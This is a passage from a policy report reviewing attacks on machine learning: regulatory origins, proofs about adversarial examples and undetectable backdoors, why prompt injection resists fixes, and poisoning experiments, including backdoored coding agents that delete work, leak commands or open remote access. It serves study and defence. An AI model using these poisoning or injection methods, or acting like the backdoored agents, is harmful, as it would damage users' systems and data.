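Many bodies adopted similar rules at about the same time partly because they reused each other's texts. In November 2023, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidelines on secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. DSIT based its code on these guidelines. The code became the basis of the ETSI standard, as Sotiropoulos explains in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

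Documents strongly support this explanation, because the government openly described the sequence. DSIT even made consistency with other countries' approaches one of its criteria for choosing a policy.

The guidelines came out in November 2023, while the British risk assessment included publications up to 10 February 2024. The assessment may have shaped the details of the code, but it cannot have been the reason for the guidelines on which the code was based. Whether DSIT would have dropped the code if the assessment had been reassuring is unknown.

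Copying can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024), the second of the two reviews for DSIT, found 45 different recommendations in 67 sources. DSIT took the overlap between industry and government recommendations as a sign that security requirements were essential. The overlap would be good evidence if each body had reached its view independently, but many read and cite each other. For example, the sources for the draft code included the 2023 guidelines and the 2023 edition of the NIST taxonomy, which Anderson co-wrote.

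Copying explains why the British code and the ETSI standard are similar, but not why anyone wrote the guidelines. The guidelines also cannot have inspired the AI Act, because the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than two years before the guidelines existed.

### Military dependence on AI

In the United States, the military motive is explicit. Congress asked the 2021 commission to study national security, and the security provisions in the defence act of December 2025 apply only to the Defense Department and its suppliers. American analysts also had some evidence that Chinese officers had considered attacking US military AI. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe a 2021 document used by the Chinese army, which calls data the "Achilles heel" of US military AI and discusses deceiving, manipulating or overwhelming American systems with data. The document is not evidence that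 the army has carried out such an attack.

The US military now depends on AI much more than it did then. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven system in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, November 2026) argues that AI analysis of large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible military strategy. It notes that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI to support military decisions, and warns that the consequences could extend to civilian uses of data.

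Frank Bradley, who leads US special operations, regards protecting databases from hostile AI agents as a key challenge, according to InternetUA's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an American news report. He was worried that future agents could alter information from the inside without anyone noticing.

These warnings are about what an enemy could do. They also came too late to explain rules written between 2021 and 2025, although they give governments a reason to keep or strengthen those rules. Outside the United States, the evidence for a military motive is weaker. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes. A version of the UK government's *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* deposited in Parliament notes that the National Cyber Strategy lists AI as vital to "cyber power", but DSIT's main arguments were about consumers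 and businesses.

Governments may also be interested in these attacks because they want to use them. Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, has suggested that the ability to hack AI could be a useful addition to the American arsenal. He has speculated that Russia kept AI weapons out of Ukraine because it knew how easily an enemy could manipulate them. Both ideas are plausible, but neither is evidence of why any government wrote defensive rules.

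### Think tanks, campaigners and security companies

Think tanks campaigned for more attention to attacks on AI. In an article published by CSET, Lohn complained that policymakers were giving the risk too little attention. Lohn believed that real attacks had already happened, because engineers had hinted at them in conversation with "a nod and a wink". Nobody outside those conversations can check this. In the same article, however, Neal Ziring of the US National Security Agency noted that research on detecting such attacks was much less mature than research on carrying them out. Some real attacks may therefore have gone unnoticed.

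CSET's work reached policymakers. The 2021 commission cited a CSET article for the estimate that less than 1% of spending on AI research and development goes to security. The citation doesn't show whether the commission would have reached a different conclusion without the article.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, makes a more direct claim of influence. It says it "directly advocated" for section 1513 of the defence act, which covers the security of AI that the Defense Department buys. This is good evidence that ARI lobbied for the provision, but it is the group's own account and does not address what Congress would have done otherwise. ARI's list of five important provisions in the act leaves out section 1512, which names more of the attacks than section 1513 does.

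Companies with a commercial interest were also involved. Peter Garraghan, who wrote the review of recommendations for DSIT, was a professor at Lancaster University and the chief executive of Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI. His review concluded that the reported risks "strongly justify" new recommendations, and DSIT quoted this in its case for acting. The draft code then recommended adversarial testing, by independent outsiders where possible, a service Mindgard could provide.

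In the United States, the commissioners included current and former leaders of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, companies that stood to gain if the government bought more AI and spent more on securing it. FedScoop names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who chaired the commission, and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business.

These interests are documented, but it is conjecture that they determined the policy, and some evidence from the British case suggests otherwise. The draft code's testing principle lists the 2023 guidelines among its sources. Those guidelines came out before Garraghan's review, so DSIT would probably have recommended testing without the review.

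## What mathematical results show

Researchers have proved, under various assumptions, that certain attacks always exist and that certain defences can never be complete. Real systems meet those assumptions to very different degrees. The proofs also can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen, because the geometry of a road-sign classifier, for example, doesn't depend on whether anyone wants to fool it.

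### Whether adversarial examples are unavoidable

The stop-sign calculation concerned a single linear classifier. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that, for some kinds of data, no classifier can be free of adversarial examples.

The proof treats an image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. Suppose the "cat" region fills less than half the cube, so the other regions together fill more than half. In a cube with many dimensions, almost every point is close, relative to the cube's width, to any set that fills at least half the cube. Only a tiny part of the cat region is therefore far from the other regions. Unless the cat pictures are concentrated in that part, a small change is enough to move most of them across the boundary.

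Let ε be the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Let U be the peak density of cat pictures, where 1 means that they are spread evenly over the cube. The share of cat pictures that the classifier either gets wrong already or would get wrong after a change of at most ε is at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This version includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). Changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each, as in the stop-sign example, gives an ε of 1. If U is also 1, at least 99.3% of cat pictures would be vulnerable.

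But pictures spread evenly over the cube would look like static. Real photographs of one kind of object resemble each other and occupy a minute share of the cube, so U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that share for three image collections and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. The theorem is correct but not useful for their photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels. On their figures, the formula guarantees nothing until the attacker can change a typical pixel by about half the brightness range, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. The attacks in their experiments typically needed changes of 1% of the range or less.

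*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class of data sits in an exponentially small volume. It also proves that a robust classifier exists if the classes sit in small regions that are far enough apart. The paper cites human vision, which small changes rarely fool, as a sign that natural images may have this structure. The proof does not provide a general way to find a robust classifier.

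Engineers have not yet found an image classifier that reliably resists these attacks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, most of them with a defence, and found that attacks became easier as image resolution rose. For one undefended model, the mean squared change needed to cause errors on 90% of the seed photographs fell tenfold as resolution rose from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more change than forcing any wrong answer. The evidence that today's image classifiers are vulnerable therefore comes from experiments, and the proofs do not show that the weakness is permanent.

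Shafahi and colleagues also assume that the classifier must label every input. Their theorem therefore does not cover a passport gate that can send doubtful faces to an officer, although an attacker could still cause long queues by making many faces look doubtful.

### Guarantees within a small radius

Certified robustness is a guarantee that no change below a stated size will alter a model's answer to a particular input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives the exact guarantee for one widely used method. The method adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each and takes the most common answer. A small change to the input barely alters the mix of noisy copies, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

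The guaranteed radius depends on the amount of noise and the size of the majority. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and at least 90% of the copies get the same answer, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, where 1.28 is the point on a standard bell curve with 90% of the area below it. More noise can widen the radius but makes the picture harder to recognise. Because the system estimates the majority from a sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability.

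On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues' model classified 49% of images correctly with a guaranteed radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, would shift each colour value by about a third of one brightness level out of 255. A sticker that covers 100 pixels and shifts each colour value by half the range has a size of about 8.7, far outside the guarantee. Later methods certify more images, but *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still reports results for radii between 0.25 and 1.

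Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such certificates may give users a false sense of security. A certificate guarantees that the answer will stay the same, not that it is right, so an input that an attacker has already altered can receive one too. The guarantee also covers only one way of measuring change. Rotating an image slightly can alter nearly every pixel, so the rotation may fall outside the guarantee, as may the cropping, masking and blurring used by the phishing attackers described earlier. According to Cullen and colleagues, the research is still far from ready for practical use. Most deployed systems have no certificate, so these limits do not yet affect them.

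### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The model does well in the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can tell any applicant which small details to change, such as the last digits of the loan amount, to get the loan approved.

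One way to build the backdoor works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company builds a signature check into the model. If the last digits of an application form a valid signature for the rest, the model gives whatever answer the company wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, and cryptographers believe such forgery is infeasible. An inspector who examined the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

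Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to hide a backdoor from an inspector who has the complete model and all its training data. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the model's first layer. To distinguish these from truly random numbers, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. For one type of network, the problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and a foundation of post-quantum cryptography.

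That proof covers only two simple kinds of network, each with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values. Developers usually train every layer of a modern network, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether the hidden backdoor would survive this. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to deep networks, and its methods to language models. Unlike ordinary training, the training it assumes ends with obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it works as before but nobody can tell how.

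These constructions also need a dishonest trainer. An outsider who only plants bad examples in the training data has less power. Kaneko (2026) proved this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* for attackers who can influence training only through the labels on those examples. If a model can learn the trigger rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples can learn it too, by running the same training. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction. However, the defender first has to obtain examples of the trigger, and the proof doesn't show how to do that.

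A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function of the input. To get the answer for a suspicious input x, the defender picks a random u, runs the model on x + u and on u, and subtracts the second output from the first. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs will almost never affect either output. The proofs cover relationships such as linear functions and shallow decision trees, which are far simpler than recognising a face.

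A buyer can't rely on testing to rule out every backdoor in a finished model, so it matters who trained the model and how. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper suggests that buyers could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the training ran as agreed, but producing the proof would take considerably more work than the training.

### Why prompt injection may have no complete fix

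The argument that prompt injection can't be completely fixed is mainly an engineering one, not a theorem. David C set it out for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The argument starts from a comparison with SQL injection, which once let attackers read or change the databases behind many websites.

Suppose a shop looks up orders by pasting a customer's name into a database command. A customer who types a quotation mark followed by code can make the database run that code. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap for the name. The database interprets the command first, then treats the name only as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

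Suppose a recruiter asks a language model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve the job application. The recruiter's software joins the CV to its own instructions, as *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes. The model then repeatedly predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word.

| Step | SQL injection | Prompt injection |
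|---|---|---|
| Outside text enters | The website pastes a name into a command | The application joins a CV to its instructions |
| The software processes it | The database separates operations from values | The model predicts the next token from all the text |
| The attack works | The database runs part of the name as code | The model follows part of the CV as an instruction |
| Developers respond | They send the name separately, as a value | They label the CV as data or train the model to ignore instructions in it |
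| Remaining risk | None wherever programmers use the fix correctly | Lower, but not zero |

A database has a boundary between commands and values that programmers can enforce, but a language model has no such boundary inside it, and a label that marks the CV as data is just more text. Training makes the model more likely to respect the label. But *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) warns that if the separation is only probable, an attacker can use automated search to find the exceptions. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that OpenAI, which makes an AI browser, has also said such attacks are likely to persist.

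David C says in some places that prompt injection may never be fully fixed and in others that it can't be. The argument rests on how current language models work, so it might not apply to a different design. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) formalizes a version of the argument, proving that if a model processes instructions and data in the same way, no amount of training can guarantee that it will resist every rewording of an attack. This is a modest result, because a finite set of examples can rarely guarantee how any model will behave on all other inputs. It does not mean that every attack succeeds, and in the paper's own small test, two models refused all five harmful requests. The theorem does not cover designs that keep instructions and data apart or that leave decisions about actions to separate software.

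*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that even perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough, because false data, such as an invoice with the wrong bank account number, can mislead an AI agent without giving it any instruction. David C therefore recommends limiting the damage with ordinary software. For instance, while an assistant is reading a stranger's email, it should have no more access than the stranger would. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may be the wrong tool.

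The history of SQL injection also shows why this kind of analysis can't predict attacks. According to David C, researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. The flaw itself had not changed, so studying it more closely would not have revealed when criminals would take an interest.

### What the law can require

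*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) notes that Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of robustness and cyber security, and to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. This wording supports reading "resilient" as something weaker than immune to attack. If the Act required immunity, nobody could lawfully sell a recruitment tool that uses a current language model to read CVs, because no developer can promise that every instruction hidden in a CV will fail.

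A regulator can still make specific demands. The maker of an image classifier could report its accuracy on images altered by a stated amount, and the buyer of a model could ask who trained it and what checks they ran. For the recruitment tool, the most useful question is what happens when an injection succeeds. The harm is much smaller if the tool can only suggest a score to a person who also reads the CV than if it can reject candidates by itself.

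Makers of machine learning systems cannot use the impossibility results to justify doing nothing. The theorem about high-dimensional cubes does not show that classifiers of real photographs cannot be defended, and the lack of a complete defence against prompt injection is not a reason to give an email assistant access to a company's payment system.

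## What controlled experiments show

Researchers build or buy a model and attack it, because proofs can't establish how well an attack works on a real model. Many of the numbers in policy documents come from these experiments, and they need careful reading. "Success" can mean that a classifier misread a single video frame, or that a coding agent issued a harmful command at least once in 32 tries. Researchers also often give the attacker things that a real attacker would have to obtain.

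### Road signs

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known evasion experiment, which used the stickers on road signs described earlier. The stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car.

The researchers had trained the classifier themselves and knew its weights. The classifier only had to name a sign already cropped from the picture, and it did not control a car. A real car first has to find the sign in the scene, using a different kind of model called an object detector. Lu, Sibai and colleagues tried an early version of the signs on two standard detectors in 2017 and found that both still recognised them. Eykholt and colleagues then designed new stickers for one detector, which missed the sign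 in 63.5% of frames outdoors.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested previously published attacks against commercial systems. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions of particular systems, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed the sign's position.

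An attack's success rate per picture can't be read as its success rate per car. Suppose a car takes 20 pictures as it approaches a stop sign, and stickers hide the sign in each picture with a probability of 84.8%. If the system needs to see the sign only once, the attack has to work in all 20 pictures. If the pictures were independent, this would happen about 4% of the time (0.848²⁰). The true figure could be much higher, because stickers that fool the model at one moment will probably still fool it a moment later.

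A car that remembers the signs it has detected is harder to attack by hiding a real sign but easier to attack with a fake one, because one brief detection may be enough. A regulator who tested the model without the rest of the system could therefore overestimate the danger from hidden signs and underestimate the danger from fake ones.

### A commercial malware detector

In July 2019 two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber announced a way to evade Cylance, an antivirus product that used machine learning to judge whether a file was malicious. They studied a copy of the software and found that it was less likely to flag files that resembled a certain video game. When they made malicious files resemble the game, the software accepted close to 90% of 384 samples.

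The Cylance test is stronger evidence than the stop sign experiment, because the product was protecting paying customers and its maker had not helped the researchers. Real attackers could also have obtained a copy and experimented in private. But the test measured only how the detector classified each file. BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, issued a fix and replied that the technique defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances and was not a universal bypass.

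According to Skylight, the weakness came from an exception the maker had added, probably to stop the product from blocking harmless programs. It therefore had little to do with the geometry that makes image classifiers vulnerable, and the maker could fix it with an update. The case shows that attackers can sometimes evade a commercial detector with little effort, but not that every detector has a similar flaw.

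### Getting poison into the training data

To poison a model, an attacker first has to get material into its training data. The attacker could do this by buying lapsed web addresses, because many large image collections are only lists of addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker in 2022 could have controlled 0.01% of either of two popular collections, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, for $60. That is about 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M. The $60 covers only control of the web addresses that host the pictures. The researchers did not poison the collections or train a model on altered pictures. They proposed low-overhead defences, including the published hashes that American guidance now recommends.

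The paper's other method is a well-timed edit to Wikipedia. But Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training set, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examines posting comments on other people's pages, a route that covers far more of the web.

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 web pages and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced existing comments with their own text, then ran the copies through the software that developers use to prepare training data. The text extraction step kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the language and quality filters kept 5.5% of the extracted comments. An attempt on a random page therefore succeeds with a probability of 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13%.

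At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the training set would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting, but they never posted on a live site, and they assumed that every page with comments would accept the attacker's text. Moderators and spam filters would block some posts. Advertisements, another way to put text on other people's pages, failed completely because their content did not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

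### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and academic partners. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. With 250 or more, they planted a backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough.

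The poisoned documents contained 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest models trained on 260 billion. The poisoned share was therefore

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016,

or 0.00016%, which is about one token in 620,000. For the smallest models, with 12 billion tokens of training data in the standard setup, the same documents made up 0.0035%.

Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, in which case larger training sets would offer some protection. At 0.1%, for example, poisoning the largest of these models would take about 155,000 documents of the same length. The experiment is good evidence against that assumption, at least for simple backdoors and models up to this size.

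The planted behaviour was nearly harmless. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model produced gibberish, which a user would notice at once and would not give the attacker access to anything. Anthropic describes such behaviours as "low-stakes". The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training.

The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. In a separate test, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean data gradually weakened it. In a third test, which was closer to real harm, they poisoned the smaller dataset used to adjust a finished model, and the trigger then made the model comply with dangerous requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their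 share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. But developers usually control that kind of data more tightly than web text.

Anthropic also points out that an attacker's main obstacle is getting a poisoned page into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee that a developer would collect one poisoned page could simply make that page longer. In the experiments, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves.

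### False medical advice

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a more harmful kind of poisoning in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. They replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with misinformation about vaccines. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, this took 2,000 articles, which another language model wrote for about $5. Harmful content in the poisoned model's medical answers rose by 4.8%. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical tests, so a hospital relying on those tests would not have noticed the poisoning.

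This attack needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about the subject. The Chinese security ministry's figures on false text appear to come from the same research. But the researchers put the articles directly into the training set, and their models were much smaller than commercial chatbots. They did not test how many false articles a developer's filters would remove, or whether later training would correct the errors.

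Graf and colleagues tested how much of a planted bias survives later training. They planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured which name the model preferred. After ordinary instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, their smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while a model about 11 times as large kept less than 15%. Post-training was a partial defence against this sort of bias, and it worked better on larger models.

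### A backdoor that survives post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite pattern for a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used a clean process to turn them into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor made the agents download and run a program from an address the attacker controlled. It survived every stage of post-training and became stronger as models got larger.

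With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the largest agent issued the harmful command for 92.7% of test requests when the trigger was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in ordinary work. The rate was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to plant.

These percentages are higher than the chance that any one run goes wrong, because the researchers ran each request 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared even once. If every request had a 1-in-300 chance of producing the command in each run, about 10% would count as successes after 32 runs. A chance of about 8% per run would be enough to score 92.7%. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a widely used agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The measure is reasonable for estimating the danger to a large group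 of users, but not to one user on one occasion.

The amount of poison also matters. A share of 0.1% was about 100 million tokens, spread over 500,000 documents. The researchers tried smaller amounts only with the weaker trigger. At 2,500 documents, the agent issued the command for 1.4% of requests, in a single training run. The paper's summary gives the success rate of about 92% and the smallest amount of poison in the same sentence, so a hurried reader could conclude that 2,500 documents produce that rate, which nobody has shown.

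Together with the 250-document study, the results suggest that a harmful action is much harder to plant than gibberish, although the two studies used different models and measures. They are also not fully independent, because Nicholas Carlini, who led the work on expired domains, co-wrote both.

### Poisoned coding agents

An attacker who publishes a finished model does not need to get into someone else's training data. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University and Microsoft, tested this in *Kerkoporta* with coding agents, which read and change software on a user's machine. The team trained two openly available models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to carry out one of three attacks when a trigger appeared in a file or other material the agent was reading. The attacks deleted the user's work, leaked the user's commands or let an outsider connect to the machine.

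The attack's highest success rate was 96.2%. Its main versions succeeded between 84.1% and 94.8% of the time on software projects that were not used to train the agents. The backdoor almost never fired without the trigger. It also worked in programs other than the one used for training, though less often. One poisoned model scored higher than the original on a test of command-line tasks, which would give people a reason to install it.

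These results required a lot of poisoned data. The final training set had one poisoned example and one harmless counterpart for every two clean examples, so a quarter of it was poisoned. When there was only one poisoned example for every ten clean ones, the attack never worked on unfamiliar projects. Someone who publishes a model could still use enough poison, because they choose all the training data. But the result suggests that an outsider who slipped a few examples into a company's own training set would fail with this method.

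The backdoor was also visible in the agent's written reasoning, which mentioned the trigger before the agent acted. When the researchers left these mentions out of the training examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger one. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might therefore catch the attack, although Syros and colleagues cite other work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looked harmless.

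Microsoft published related warnings in the same month. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) described how poisoned datasets and models can make coding agents run an attacker's programs. Three people co-wrote both that post and *Kerkoporta*. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) covers a different method, in which researchers turned an agent into a "sleeper" by editing fewer than ten of the model's neurons. Advanced AI agents could find the suspicious edits, so this backdoor is far from undetectable in the cryptographic sense. Kobie (2026) reported in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft had not seen the technique in the wild.

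### Research agents and planted datasets

AI agents can also be misled by bad data that they find while working. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, call this "indirect data poisoning", although it does not affect training. They altered datasets on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and wrote misleading descriptions for them. They then asked three commercial agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to research the subjects. The requests did not mention the datasets.

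In 49.56% of 450 runs, the agent's final report contained the false finding without a warning. This rate ranged from 31.3% for the GPT-5.5 agent to 62.0% for the Gemini agent. The agents noticed the manipulation in only 6% of runs. It made no significant difference whether the false data contradicted an established finding or exaggerated it.

A fairly simple defence worked well. The researchers told the agents to check where each dataset came from, look for papers that cited it, compare it with related data and search for statistical oddities. No agent then presented the false finding without a warning, although the agents still used the planted dataset in 40% of runs. Telling an agent only to behave like a rigorous scientist was less effective, and the attack still succeeded 16.67% of the time.

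To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept the datasets in private repositories and modified the hosting sites' responses so that the repositories looked public. This was responsible, but the agents retrieved the planted data in 84.22% of runs, and that rate is hard to interpret because an unknown dataset on the open web might be much harder to find. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that success may depend mainly on retrieval.

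### Federated learning under realistic conditions

Federated learning lets many parties train one model without handing over their data. Each participant, such as a phone, trains a copy on its own data and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. A dishonest participant can send harmful changes, and many published experiments report that such attacks work well. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt representative attacks and tested them on images, text and tables under more realistic conditions.

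Controlled experiments show that idealised tests often overstate the risk from these attacks. Under practical conditions, the attacks became less stable and depended more on the dataset. Several that had looked consistently strong lost their effect or visibly damaged the model's normal performance, and that damage would help a defender notice them.

One reason is that many experiments let a fixed number of attackers take part in every round of training, while a real server picks participants at random. Suppose there are 100 participants and the server picks ten each round. To be 99% sure of having at least four of the ten, an attacker has to control roughly 70 of the 100. With ten compromised participants, the attacker would get four or more into a given round less than 1% of the time.

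Chen and colleagues also consider attacks that must last five rounds in a row. If the server picks a tenth of the participants each time, the chance of it picking a particular participant in all five rounds is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. An attacker with many compromised phones would have better odds, so this example exaggerates the difficulty for a large operation. Seven of the nine industry platforms that the researchers list offer no specific protection against poisoning. The study is a reason to discount the published success rates for federated learning, but it did not test poisoned web text or published models, which don't involve random selection of participants.

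### From a test to a victim

Each of these experiments leaves out steps that a real attacker would have to complete.

| Experiment | What counted as success | What an attacker would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, 2018 | A classifier misread a cropped picture | Fool a complete car for as long as it takes to cause harm |
| Cylance, 2019 | The detector accepted a malicious file | Deliver the file and get past any other defences |
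| Carlini and colleagues | Control of 0.01% of a dataset would cost $60 | Use that control to make a model misbehave |
| Souly and colleagues | A trigger produced gibberish | Get the documents collected, survive post-training and gain something from gibberish |
| Hu and colleagues | An agent issued a harmful command at least once in 32 runs | Get the documents collected and evade any checks on commands |
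| Syros and colleagues | An agent carried out a harmful command | Persuade people to install the model and get the trigger into their files |
| Gyevnár and colleagues | A report contained a false finding without a warning | Get the dataset found and the report believed |

Getting an attacker's documents into the training data, a step missing from these experiments, can take a very large number of attempts. If comments were the only way in and 0.13% of attempts succeeded, the 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result would take almost 400 million attempts, and the 2,500 documents behind the 1.4% result would take about two million. Both figures are far larger than the phrase "250 documents" suggests, though an attacker might find a better route, such as running websites or buying lapsed domains, that takes fewer attempts.

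Tests can also understate the danger, because researchers have limited computing power and avoid harming anyone. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size across the range they could test, and commercial models are far larger. A criminal can also keep trying methods until one works, and needs only a few careless victims. For example, someone who publishes a poisoned coding model needs to fool only some of the people who download models from strangers, not a large AI company.

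Attackers also have alternatives that these experiments do not measure. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from the US research centre Sandia National Labs, warns that attacks from the academic literature "may fail in real-world situations". Smith and Ingram think an intruder who already has access to a company's computers will often find it more practical to attack the AI system by ordinary means than by mathematical methods. For instance, a thief who can already change the records in a payment system has little reason to spend months poisoning the model that checks them.

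## Government research programmes on hidden backdoors and robustness

TrojAI, a US programme on backdoors, is the clearest case of a government paying to study an attack on AI before anyone had seen it in use. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced it in February 2019. The researchers learned to find many kinds of backdoor in test models. When they tried their methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack.

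### Why IARPA started early

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of IARPA's TrojAI programme (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), explains that IARPA expected AI to become more powerful and to spread into critical systems. Many organisations buy or download models that someone else trained, and they rarely see the training data. TrojAI therefore concentrated on inspecting the finished model.

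IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) describes a programme originally planned to last two years. In 2022 IARPA extended it to more kinds of AI and expanded its work from detecting backdoors to also removing them, because throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. Work on large language models began only after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023.

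### How the blind tests worked

*Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes a simple example of the attack, in which someone adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to the training data and labels them as speed limit signs. Over the whole programme, NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for tasks ranging from reading road signs to detecting malware, and planted backdoors like this in about half of them.

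In a typical round, NIST published some of the models and revealed which ones had backdoors, so that teams could develop detectors. Each team then submitted its detector as a self-contained software package. NIST ran it on models the team had never seen, on a machine without internet access, so that nobody could study the test models by hand. Teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and might gradually tune a detector to the hidden models, so NIST often held back another set to check for this.

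The testers also had to make the backdoored models good at their ordinary task. Otherwise a detector could have scored well just by spotting badly trained models.

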